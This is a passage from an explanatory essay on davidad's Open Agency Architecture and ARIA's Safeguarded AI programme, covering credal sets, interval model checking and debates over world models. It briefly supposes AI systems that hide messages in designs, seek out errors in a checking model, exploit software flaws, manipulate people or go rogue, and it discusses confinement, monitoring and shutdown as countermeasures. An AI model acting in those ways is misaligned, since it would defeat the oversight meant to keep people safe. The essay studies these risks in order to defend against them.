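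The number of calculations needed for an exact answer grows quickly, because the program has to try every setting of the unknowns. With 40 unknowns, that means about a trillion calculations, and Liell-Cock and Staton point out that in general no method avoids this growth. They offer two faster, approximate methods. One adjusts the unknowns little by little towards a worse result, but it can miss the worst case, and in a test with up to 13 unknowns it stayed accurate only up to seven. The other computes with whole ranges at once. Its bounds always contain the true ones, so it is the only one of the two that could support a safety certificate, but the bounds can be much too wide. For the red, green and blue example with one unknown, it returns −5 to 5 instead of 0.

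The language can also incorporate new evidence, but it updates each distribution separately, so it has the same defect that led Kosoy and Appel to generalise credal sets.

### From one thesis to the next

ARIA planned to fund this theoretical work first. davidad wanted to let researchers change course every few months and to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's results. Sarkis and Zanasi's extension of Liell-Cock and Staton's model does well by that measure. The programme also had a machine-learning strand, in which a single organisation would adapt leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train policies. Another strand covered applications such as balancing electricity grids.

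ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive without ARIA's help. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and davidad quickly agreed. The £18m set aside for the strand went to the tools for writing models and checking proofs.

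Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, then succeeded davidad as programme director, and he became an adviser. Her May 2026 thesis still calls for "an epistemic framework that hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty", but that passage no longer includes the demand for a single monad. The thesis also lists moving from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic models" as one way to extend what people can formally verify.

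The first applications, however, are in cybersecurity. davidad's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. ARIA's new thesis cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, including an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. A proof that a firewall never lets through a forbidden message has to cover every possible message, but it needs no probabilities. If the firewall succeeds, we would learn a lot about AI-written proofs but little about credal sets. Power grids and epidemics, where uncertainty is much harder to quantify, come later in the programme, which ends in 2027.

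### Provers, not simulators

davidad described his current view of world models in a 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz said he had never understood how anyone could become confident enough in a world model to let an AI do whatever the model approves. It seemed to him that the uncertainty had only moved from one place to another.

davidad answered that people often take a world model for a simulator. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Such a proof could combine results from different parts of the model, each of which relies on stated assumptions about the others. It could be far too complicated for humans to follow, so long as a program can check it and it rests on scientific assumptions that the scientific community can understand.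 He expects those assumptions to be fairly simple, because the best scientific theories are simple even though the best engineering designs are not.

The proof may also use neural networks. Finding how a fluid will flow is hard, but if a network proposes a solution, a checker can measure how far it departs from the equations of fluid dynamics. The assumptions would still be written in explicit symbols, and davidad thought many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would have to audit them with help from AI.

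A very capable AI confined to a secure computer would then solve problems stated in the model's language, such as designing a face mask of a given cost, weight and efficiency. To stop it from hiding a message in the design, people would add tie-breaking rules until only one best answer remained, and the AI would have to prove it had found that answer. davidad guessed that such tasks generate 5 to 12% of GDP.

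Most of this is still theory. davidad said the programme had so far paid mainly for mathematics, and that a document of several hundred pages on how to combine models at different scales was due in September. He expected useful modelling tools at the end of 2027. Programmers had begun to write the programme's proof assistant, which is also a database that many AI agents can work on at once. It would check proofs piece by piece as the agents build them, and accept results from Lean, a widely used proof checker.

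### The end of the plan to coordinate

The 2024 thesis also had a political aim. davidad argued that governments and companies might agree not to use powerful AI without quantitative safety guarantees if the method could make the world safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He supported this with a simple two-player game. Under the pessimistic views he thought most people held, each player prefers to race. If the wait is shorter and the benefits are larger, each player does better by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too.

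In the interview he said he had worked on this premise from 2022 until 2025 and no longer believed in it. He still thought the method was technically possible, but he pointed to a late-2025 Reuters report about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. He argued that, whether or not the project works, China's leaders have reason to think it will, which removes their incentive to slow down. He also thought that fewer people now saw a catastrophe as likely, which makes a pause less attractive to companies and governments. The May 2026 thesis likewise treats timely international agreement as less likely and emphasizes making society more resilient.

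The original schedule was five to ten years from 2022, which davidad now thinks is too slow to prevent dangerous AI. He expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be well aligned, and he wants to give the aligned ones tools for building reliable software and equipment. He thinks the aligned systems could form a coalition strong enough to contain the rogue ones, but only if they can prove things to one another. He still thinks the United States and China could make a narrower agreement to keep their most capable models from the general public, because each could honour it and keep racing.

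## Whether such a world model can be built

davidad never claimed that engineers already knew how to build the OAA. In a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he described it as a research agenda plus a story about how the results would fit together, and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time. He expected existing model-checking methods to scale badly without help from AI. But he thought the hard part, and the one to work on first, was a framework for assembling a world model out of many smaller ones.

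Most of the doubts others have raised would apply to any formal world model on this scale. The few that concern credal sets have better answers than the rest.

### Tools that already compute with ranges

When Kolly and Segerie explained the plan in April 2023, they knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation and did not know how anyone would train a policy in one. They also reported Kosoy's remark that only three people in the world fully understood the series of posts setting out her and Appel's theory. Such a shortage sounds nearly fatal to davidad's plan, which needs a great many scientists to review the model.

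But the remark was about the whole theory, and the OAA uses only a small part of it. A reviewer would mostly read statements such as "this transformer fails between 1% and 3% of the time". Kosoy and Appel have also stopped recommending the original series to newcomers, because its notation is obsolete and they did not write it for teaching. A note in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* refers readers to a newer introduction by Brittany Gelb, which focuses on credal sets.

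Reviewers would probably have more trouble with the language used to combine the parts of the model. davidad wanted to base it on category theory, the abstract mathematics of how structures relate to one another. Kolly and Segerie feared that experts would struggle to check work in such a language, though they mentioned AlgebraicJulia, software meant to make this kind of mathematics usable by non-mathematicians. Replacing every credal set in the model with a single distribution would not remove this difficulty.

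Engineers have long worked with interval Markov decision processes, models in which the probability of moving from one state to another is a range. The ranges for each action define a simple credal set over the next state. The established model checkers PRISM and Storm can compute worst cases for such models, and a newer package, IntervalMDP.jl, can do so on graphics processors.

Suppose a delivery robot's next move has three possible results. It arrives with a probability between 85% and 95%, is delayed with a probability between 5% and 12%, and falls with a probability of at most 3%. Its chance of finishing the job safely is 1 if it arrives, 0.9 if it is delayed and 0 if it falls. The checker first gives every result its minimum probability, which accounts for 90%. It then hands out the remaining 10% to the worst results first: 3% to falling, which is the most the model allows, and 7% to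 delay. The lower expectation is

0.85 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.958.

A step with ranges takes little more computation than a step with exact probabilities, because the only extra work is sorting the results from worst to best.

The main obstacle is the model's size. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world give about a million possible states, and forty give about a trillion. If every state has ten actions with ten possible results each, the million-state model contains 100 million probability ranges, which take up about 1.6 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. The trillion-state model takes up 1.6 petabytes, and a model of a single town would include far more than forty facts. Storing exact probabilities instead of ranges would halve the memory, which makes no practical difference at this scale.

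Model builders therefore have to lump states together, and credal sets help with this. Suppose a tank's chance of overheating in the next minute rises steadily from 2% at 80 degrees to 3% at 81. If a checker treats the whole degree as one state, any single probability will be wrong for some temperatures in it, but the range from 2% to 3% is correct for all of them. Half-degree states would halve the width of the range and double the number of states. In a model with twelve quantities like temperature, halving every step would multiply the number of states by 4,096. davidad expected AI tools to learn most of the lumping. He maintained that a checker could get correct bounds in finite time even for a model with infinitely many states, but accepted that the bounds might be too loose to use.

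The policy that the checker has to examine is a neural network, and methods for verifying neural networks have improved quickly. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. davidad pointed to a competition in which contestants proved that an image classifier, VGG16, resists certain small changes to its input. This is much easier than checking a policy over thousands of steps in a changing world. In 2023, model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning worked only in simple environments such as Atari games.

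### The missing Super Mario

The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's annex called for a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" in the third quarter of 2023, and then for applying the same framework to electricity grids. In a later review of the post, Segerie wrote that nobody had published one after two years. He reasoned that if the toy was easy to make, someone should have made it by then, and that if it was hard, people ought to know. He had heard that the AI Objectives Institute had tried something, but knew of nothing public. The lack of any prototype was his main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers.

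A researcher who had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year replied that they had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be. They had asked Kosoy, who could not guess either. The researcher was very sceptical of the plan because the only part they knew something about seemed to be nonsense.

The phrase has a simple reading if "infra-Bayesian" means what davidad mostly meant by it. The programmers would write down the rules of the game but give some probabilities only as ranges, for example that an enemy turns round at the edge of a platform between 20% and 70% of the time. The checker would then compute the lowest probability that a trained player finishes the level. This is an interval Markov decision process with graphics added. It doesn't require Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning, which may be why the phrase baffled people who knew that theory.

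Another commenter made a similar guess and suggested that ARIA was skipping video games to go straight to physical systems. But ARIA later invited self-contained prototypes in increasingly advanced environments in a funding call, and gave Atari games as an example. The closest thing to the promised toy example may still be a robot that makes two moves, written in Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language.

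One sceptic complained that most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations, and wanted small prototypes to test the points people disagree on. The sceptic expected these to fail, and thought it better to find out early. A game would be a good test of the modelling language and the checker, but a poor test of whether people can choose credal sets of the right width, because the game's designer decides what is true in it. An electricity grid would test this better, since nobody knows the true failure rates in advance and the modellers can turn out to be wrong.

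### How much the model would have to cover

davidad agreed that the world model would be one of humanity's biggest science projects, but he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that took billions of dollars to build. Kolly and Segerie tried to make this plausible by comparing the model to Microsoft Flight Simulator. Sufficiently capable AI systems could write programs like that quickly, they argued, and going through two million scientific papers to extract the few crucial facts would be only a bit harder. A commenter guessed that the job would take 60 years instead of six.

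Kolly and Segerie argue that the model need not include all of physics, because a policy that passes the check will be too cautious to carry out risky physics experiments. The modellers would "only" need quantum chemistry and the levels above it. A commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry objected to the "only". Chemists still cannot reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material will be a superconductor, and simulating a cube one nanometre across can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days.

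A credal set partly solves this problem. If nobody can predict how a material will behave, the model can leave its behavior unspecified, and the checker will reject any plan whose safety depends on it. This is acceptable for running a power grid with known equipment, but much less so for plans that rely on new chemistry, which is one of the things people would want a very capable AI for.

Software raises the same difficulty. One commenter asked for a very modest guarantee, that a screen would always show which Python program a computer was running. An AI could defeat this by exploiting an undiscovered flaw. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or whether someone would first have to verify all the hardware and software. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the extra cost alone might refute the comparison with the Large Hadron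 Collider.

The reply was that the model doesn't need a list of flaws. It can treat anything it cannot rule out as possible, and the trainers can penalise every action that might exploit a flaw. Programmers already check software in this way with a method called abstract interpretation, which considers everything a program could do and some things it could not. It raises false alarms but does not miss a real violation. Under this scheme, an AI that adds up a column of figures can pass even on a computer full of flaws, because addition is very unlikely to trigger one.

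The commenter accepted that proving an action harmless is easier than proving a computer flawless, but doubted that anyone could soon prove harmlessness at a competitive price. The commenter also pointed out that computers are the easy case, since nobody knows how to begin proving that a sentence will not persuade people in ways they would have objected to beforehand.

In all these cases, caution leaves fewer plans that can pass. davidad thought the most likely failure was an AI that does nothing. But he thought plans for some ambitious tasks would still pass, such as building robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. The script removes most of the problem of persuasion because it tightly limits what the robots can say. More generally, he wanted the most capable systems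 to influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people had agreed on. Joe Collman, another commenter, answered that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, for instance by leaving information out.

### Whether the model must be as smart as the AI

davidad and 16 co-authors, among them Stuart Russell and Joseph Halpern, later presented a broader family of such designs. Under Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a long argument took place about how good the model has to be. A critic called it very likely unworkable to build an understandable model that predicts the world as well as the AI does, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Being cautious across a set of models would not help much, in the critic's view, because most of the work lies in getting a model good enough to show the harm at all.

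Joar Skalse, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, and only for the outputs the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it.

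The critic answered that the variables in the specification can depend on anything else in the world. Predicting only those variables might be like predicting only the text of scientific papers, in lower case, which is hardly easier than predicting text in general. The critic also wanted to see an interesting case that engineers cannot verify with existing tools but could verify with a new world model, and thought a perfectly understandable model as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be useless for this.

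Skalse agreed that such a model would be little help in proving safety, because GPT-3's abilities were broad and shallow, while a proof needs deep knowledge of a narrow subject. His example was a detailed model of the human body, which does not exist yet but which AI tools might help build. With it, developers could prove that a drug-designing AI does not propose chemicals that are harmful to swallow, even if the AI has a lot of information that the model leaves out.

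Which of them is right depends on the specification. Skalse's examples work because engineers can list the ways a system could fail, or rule out the unlisted ones by assumption. For example, a proof that a protocol is secure assumes that nobody bribes an employee for the key. Similarly, a proof that an AI never sends a message outside a particular channel needs a model of the machine and its connections, but not of politics. The critic's argument is strongest for a specification like "This plan will not cause a catastrophe in the next ten years", because the harm could come through markets, epidemics, elections or inventions.

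The critic also asked how anyone could act while being conservative over a million models. In defence of working with sets, Skalse replied that if someone picks a building at random from anywhere on Earth, the chance of any particular floor plan may be below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. A specification about something similarly common can hold in nearly every model in the set, however much the models differ in other ways.

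Unlike davidad, Skalse did not insist on a model that people can understand. He compared the usual method, in which developers hire people to look for bad behaviour and then train it away, with checking a policy against a learned model. Suppose developers want to know that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves. Human testers can play against it, but they may never try some strategies. Alternatively, the developers can train a second network to predict how the pieces move, use ordinary statistics to estimate how often it errs, and prove that the program cannot lose within that many moves if the pieces move as the network predicts. The rules of chess are far simpler than good play, so the second network is much easier to get right than the chess program.

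Skalse admits that the chess program might seek out the errors. If the learned rules are wrong about one position in a million, they are wrong about a million positions out of a trillion, and a strong player has an incentive to reach one of them. Like davidad, he would monitor the model's predictions while the system runs, and shut the program down or switch to a safe mode if a prediction failed; in chess, noticing the failure late would mean losing one game.

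### Learning the ranges from data

Someone also has to supply the numbers in a credal set. This is straightforward for events that engineers can test. Action A in the earlier example had a fault rate between 0 and 3%. A hundred trials without a fault would support that range, because if the true rate were above 3%, the chance of such a result would be below 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Nineteen more trials without a fault would bring the upper limit below 2.5%, and the plan to use A twice would then pass.

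A large model contains many ranges, and if each has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 in a thousand will be wrong. To be 95% confident that all thousand are right, the engineers need about 326 fault-free trials for each range instead of 100, which is feasible. But showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million times takes about three million trials, under conditions like those in which people will use the system. Nobody can run that many trials of a pandemic policy, for example, so the ranges for rare disasters have to come from scientific theory and expert judgement, as exact probabilities would.

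Kosoy and Appel have studied a harder problem, in which an agent learns by acting and does not know which credal set describes its world. They measure success by regret, here the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the right set from the start. If regret after N rounds is at most 10√N, then average regret per round is at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million, so the agent eventually does about as well per round as if it had known the set.

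In 2024 Kosoy proved bounds on regret for a class of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and each option has an unknown credal set over its results. In 2025 she and Appel extended the theory to reinforcement learning. Their bounds hold even if an adversary picks a new distribution from the set in every round, in response to everything the agent has done. These results are good evidence that an agent can in principle learn with credal sets, including in worlds too complex for it to describe exactly. The theory is not yet a practical method, because the 2025 work does not address how much computing time the learning would take. A single bound for all hypotheses requires a limit on their complexity.

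A regret bound is also the wrong kind of guarantee for a system that must never cause a catastrophe. An average loss of 0.01 over a million rounds still allows a total loss of 10,000, and the agent may suffer much of it early, while it is learning. The OAA avoids this by having people and AI tools finalize the credal sets before anyone deploys a policy. Kosoy and Appel's results could still be useful for fitting the sets to data in a simulation or a laboratory, where mistakes do little harm.

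### What better AI changes

All but the newest of these objections date from a time when AI systems were much worse at programming and formal proof. Kolly and Segerie said that the plan was impossible in 2023 and would need help from almost generally intelligent systems. One project they suggested was to teach a language model to translate English into PRISM's modelling language, by having it describe existing PRISM models in English and then training it on the same pairs in reverse. Today's systems write long programs and computer-checked proofs, so this sort of translation is no longer a serious obstacle.

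The same progress makes the lack of a prototype harder to excuse, because a small game with a few unknown probabilities, a trained player and a worst-case check is now a modest programming job. The objection about software flaws has also weakened, since the price of verified software depends largely on the labour of writing proofs, which AI can increasingly supply. This fits ARIA's decision to start with cybersecurity.

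Better provers help less with the size of the model. They can find ways to group states or split up a problem, but the number of cases still grows exponentially. They also cannot establish whether a transformer really fails at most 3% of the time.

The AI being checked is improving as well. This hardly matters for a closed system such as a firewall, because the proof already covers every message. For an open-ended plan, a more capable planner has more ways to cause harm that the model does not show, so the modellers have to keep improving the model to match. Kolly and Segerie thought that an AI able to build the world model could already do publishable machine-learning research, and so perhaps improve itself. If they were right, AI able to build the model would arrive no earlier than the danger the plan is meant to prevent, and the builders would have to finish and check the model while other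 developers held back.
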